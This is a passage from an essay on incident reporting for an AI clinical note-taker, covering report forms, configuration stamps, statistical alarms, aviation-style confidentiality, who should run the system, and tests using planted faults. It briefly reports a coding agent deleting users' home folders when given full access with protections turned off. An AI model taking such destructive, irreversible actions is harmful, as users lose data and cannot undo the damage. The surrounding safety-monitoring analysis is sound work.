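The 12 existing forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields. People who receive reports want detail, while people who send them want to finish quickly. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, but a doctor between patients has time for less. In the note-taker, the doctor could highlight the wrong passage, choose a category such as "wrong dose", and say whether the error reached a patient. A comment would be optional. Every question should allow "not sure", since security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI had trouble without that option.

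Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another product. Most forms collect only the model's name, and users often could not provide more if asked, so software has to supply the rest.

The stamp should include settings that customers control. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), described a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computer and turned off its protections. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A stamp with only the model version would have grouped these users with people whose settings protected them.

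If a developer objects that the stamp would reveal trade secrets such as the developer's system prompt, the stamp can record a *hash* of the prompt instead. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and it changes whenever the text does. Two hospitals could then see that their systems have different prompts by comparing the hashes, without reading the prompts themselves.

Gailmard and colleagues consider usage figures essential for interpreting reports. Here, the developer would count notes and active doctors for each configuration every day. It could keep the totals confidential, because the tests described earlier need only each configuration's share of use. A developer could make a faulty configuration look better by overstating its share, so hospitals should be able to check their own counts against the developer's.

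Duplicate reports need different treatment here than in aviation. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the US system for confidential aviation reports merges several reports into one incident. If a doctor and a pharmacist report the same note, their reports should also count once. But reports of the same fault in 40 different notes must stay separate, because the number of reports is the evidence. To limit the influence of frequent reporters, the weekly check can count each doctor once per category and use the number of active doctors as the measure of exposure.

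Dai and colleagues also worry about people gaming the system, as in *review bombing*, when a crowd posts hostile reviews of a product. A language model makes this easier by rewording one complaint a thousand times, so comparing the texts may not reveal the copies. Accepting reports only from inside the product, each linked to a real session, would make such a campaign much harder. AI agents that use a product might also report every failed step, while people report few of theirs. Analysts should label and test the agents' reports separately, or the configurations that agents use most will look the worst.

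Before any reports arrive, the developer should publish the statistical threshold that will start an investigation and the deadline for starting it. Otherwise it can always find a reason to wait for more reports. The threshold should apply only to minor errors. If a doctor reports that an error seriously harmed a patient, someone should read the report the same day.

### One fault from first report to correction

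Suppose 60 hospitals use the note-taker in 50 configurations and write 200,000 notes a week. On a Monday, the company sends new instructions to 30 of the hospitals. Under these instructions, the model should copy the dose from the patient's medication list when a doctor continues a drug without naming the dose. Six of the 30 hospitals, including North, still use an old version of the connector, the program that fetches this list from the hospital's records. The old version supplies the total daily dose instead of the single dose.

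On Tuesday, a doctor at North tells a patient to keep taking 500 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The draft lists the dose as 1,000 mg twice a day. The doctor corrects it, highlights the line, chooses "wrong dose" and marks that the error didn't reach the patient. The software adds the stamp and sends her a receipt.

Normally, 0.5% of notes have a wrong dose and doctors report 5% of these, so the company receives about 50 such reports a week. The six hospitals write 10% of the notes, have 10% of the active doctors and send about five of these reports a week. The fault raises their error rate to 2% and their reports to about 20 a week. North's reports rise from about one a week to three or four, which its staff could easily mistake for chance variation.

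Each week, the company checks whether any configuration sends more than 1.5 times its share of reports. It uses the betting test described earlier, with λ at 0.5 and an alarm at $1,000 to allow for 50 configurations. The imaginary dollar bet on the six hospitals' configuration grows to about $36 after one week and about $1,270 after two, which sets off the alarm. If these hospitals' doctors report at most 1.25 times as readily as average, the configuration's error rate is at least 1.2 times the average.

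The next day, the company restores the old instructions at the six hospitals, before anyone knows the cause. GM could have acted in the same way on its weak switches. The stamps already narrow the search, because reports are normal at hospitals that have the new instructions with the new connector, and at those that have the old connector with the old instructions. Engineers then replay 1,000 recorded consultations, with permission, through all four combinations:

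| Wrong doses per 1,000 consultations | Old connector | New connector |
|---|---|---|
| **Old instructions** | 5 | 5 |
| **New instructions** | 20 | 5 |

The fault occurs only when the new instructions are used with the old connector, so a test of either change alone would have missed it. The company updates the connector at the six hospitals, repeats the replay and turns the new instructions back on.

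By the time the alarm went off, the six hospitals had produced about 800 drafts with wrong doses, and doctors had reported about 40. The stamp lets the hospitals list all 40,000 notes written with the faulty combination, search them for continued drugs, and correct any that doctors signed without noticing the wrong dose. This search may help patients more than the alarm does.

The company then tells each doctor who reported the problem what was wrong and when it was fixed, and warns the other doctors at the six hospitals. The warning will probably prompt more reports of wrong doses, so analysts should record its date. To confirm that the correction worked, they should check a random sample of new notes instead of waiting for complaints to fall.

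### Confidentiality and trust

Aviation has the best-known example of people reporting their own mistakes. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

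The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by paying for a confidential reporting system and asking NASA to run it. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and its analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter. Under a federal rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*, the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It may also waive the penalty for a violation it learns about in another way. A 2017 NASA briefing lists the conditions for a waiver, which include reporting within ten days and having no violation in the previous five years.

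Pilots therefore benefit from reporting quickly. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. In February 2026, it received 8,846 and issued 36 safety alerts, about one for every 250 reports. But like MAUDE, it cannot show how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common.

Immunity is not enough to make such a system work. NASA runs a similar one for railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete closely and are reluctant to share technical information, and the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs.

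An AI note-taker is a more promising case than AI in general, because the people reporting are doctors in ordinary workplaces. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A hospital could promise not to discipline anyone for errors they report promptly, with exceptions like those in aviation, but immunity from patients' lawsuits would require a law.

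The reports should be confidential, not anonymous. If nobody knows which doctor sent a report, investigators cannot ask that doctor what happened, and analysts cannot tell whether 20 reports came from one person or from 20. A small independent office could keep the names and give everyone else a code for each reporter.

Patients' privacy also needs protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organizations had replaced names with codes. The weekly check needs only the category, date, stamp and reporter's code, so the recording and the draft can stay at the hospital until an investigator has a reason to see them.

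Companies also hesitate to keep records of harm, which plaintiffs could use against them. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, observes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". Those records would be enough for the weekly check.

Like GovAI, Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbor for companies that report promptly, unless they have been willfully negligent. A broad safe harbor could deprive injured patients of evidence. As a compromise, the law could follow aviation's exception for accidents and protect reports of errors that harmed nobody, but not evidence about injuries. Companies would still be exposed to liability, because 40 reports of doubled doses that harmed nobody would show a court that the company knew of the danger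 before a patient was hurt.

### Who should run it?

Dai and colleagues distinguish between reporting systems run by the developer, by an organization that uses the product, and by an outsider. Each operator would have different information and different reasons to keep quiet.

| Operator | What it can see | What it has reason to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All configurations, their use and recent changes | Faults that could cost sales or lead to lawsuits |
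| Customer, such as a hospital | Its own notes, staff and patients' outcomes | Its own configuration mistakes, poor equipment and harm to patients |
| Public body | Whatever others send, possibly about several products | Problems that reflect badly on its own supervision |

The developer is best placed to run the weekly check because only it can see how much people use each configuration, and it can reverse a change within hours. But it could ignore an alarm or define the system's scope so narrowly that it excludes embarrassing faults.

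A hospital can judge whether a dose was wrong and learn what happened to the patient. But in the example, North had only three or four reports a week and could not have known that five other hospitals had the same problem. North could also be at fault, for instance if it had postponed the connector update to save money.

A public body would have less reason to protect a product, but it might still have some. Wei and Heim point out that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputation, which is one argument for choosing an agency that does not regulate the industry. People also seldom report product problems to the government. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority.

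In the most convincing arrangement, doctors report inside the product, and the developer runs the check and investigates. Copies of the stamped reports and the shares of use also go automatically to the hospitals and to an independent body, which repeats the check, so someone else will know if the developer ignores an alarm. Sending copies is the easier part, because FLARE-AI already produces reports in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. Getting developers to share their usage figures would probably take a clause in hospitals' contracts or a legal duty.

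It is less clear which public body should do this. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports on AI medical devices through the FDA's existing channels, but the FDA would first have to add fields for the site and configuration. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends a new agency to investigate significant AI incidents. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because collecting evidence that increases powerful companies' liability is politically difficult. If governments follow that advice, hospitals may have to organize the independent check themselves.

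The system would also need lasting funding. Dai and colleagues warn that many outside audits depend on foundation money and close when it runs out. UberCheats, a browser extension they describe as once widely praised, no longer exists. Repeating a weekly calculation on a few thousand counts costs little, but reading reports is expensive. If doctors commented as often as those in San Francisco, the 60 hospitals would send about 1,900 comments a week. A language model could sort them, so that people would read only the reports of serious harm and the reports behind each alarm (about 40 in the example).

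### Could automatic log analysis replace reports?

A developer that keeps records of every session might not need anyone to report problems. Dai and colleagues describe Anthropic's Clio, which groups similar conversations and has Claude label each group. This can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Clio also covers people who never report anything, so differences in reporting habits do not affect it.

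For the doubled doses, this objection is largely right. If doctors corrected half of the wrong doses before signing, the six hospitals' records would contain about 200 corrections a week, ten times the number of reports. Doctors also change doses for other reasons, but comparing correction rates between configurations would probably have revealed the fault within days. Any note-taker company that can see edits should run this comparison alongside the check on reports.

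Logs are much less useful when the record looks normal. "Metformin 1,000 mg twice a day" is a common prescription, and if the doctor signs the draft without noticing the error, nothing in the log marks it as wrong. A pharmacist or the patient may notice later and report it. Logs may also be unavailable, for example when a hospital keeps its sessions private or another company hosts an open-weight model.

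Even a company with complete logs has to know what to measure. OpenAI's product statistics showed no problem with Codex, but an early trend in users' feedback pointed engineers to compaction. Dai and colleagues regard log analysis and individual reports as complementary. Reports are better at revealing an unexpected kind of fault, and logs then give a better measure of how many people it affects.

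### How to test the system

Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster responses, and Dai and colleagues write that only a real implementation can show whether their approach works. A company could start by replaying, in order, the reports from the period of a fault it has already explained, and noting when the weekly check would have raised an alarm. Anthropic could do this for the requests it misrouted in August 2025 if it can still match complaints to servers. The replay should also include months without known faults, to count false alarms.

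History covers only the faults that someone eventually found, so a stricter test is to plant a harmless fault, such as printing the heading "Medications" twice in some notes from one configuration. The hospitals would agree in advance, and doctors would know that such tests happen but not when. The company could measure how long the system took to raise an alarm and whether the stamp identified the right configuration.

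Planted faults would also help estimate how often doctors at each hospital report errors. If North and South each received 1,000 doubled headings, and North's doctors reported 50 while South's reported 10, the reporting rates would be 5% and 1%. Doctors may be more willing to report a wrong dose than a cosmetic mistake, so these rates would not apply directly to doses. But a fivefold difference would be a good reason not to compare the two hospitals' complaints without a sample audit.

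The company could measure false alarms by randomly dividing the doctors who use one configuration into two groups and giving each group a different label. Both groups would use the same configuration, so any alarm would be false. If the permitted false alarm probability is 5%, about five or fewer of 100 such tests should raise an alarm.

Finally, a hospital network could introduce the system at a random half of its sites and compare how long faults last with and without it. Real faults may be too rare for a quick answer, so the network could plant the same harmless faults at both sets of sites and see where staff notice them first.
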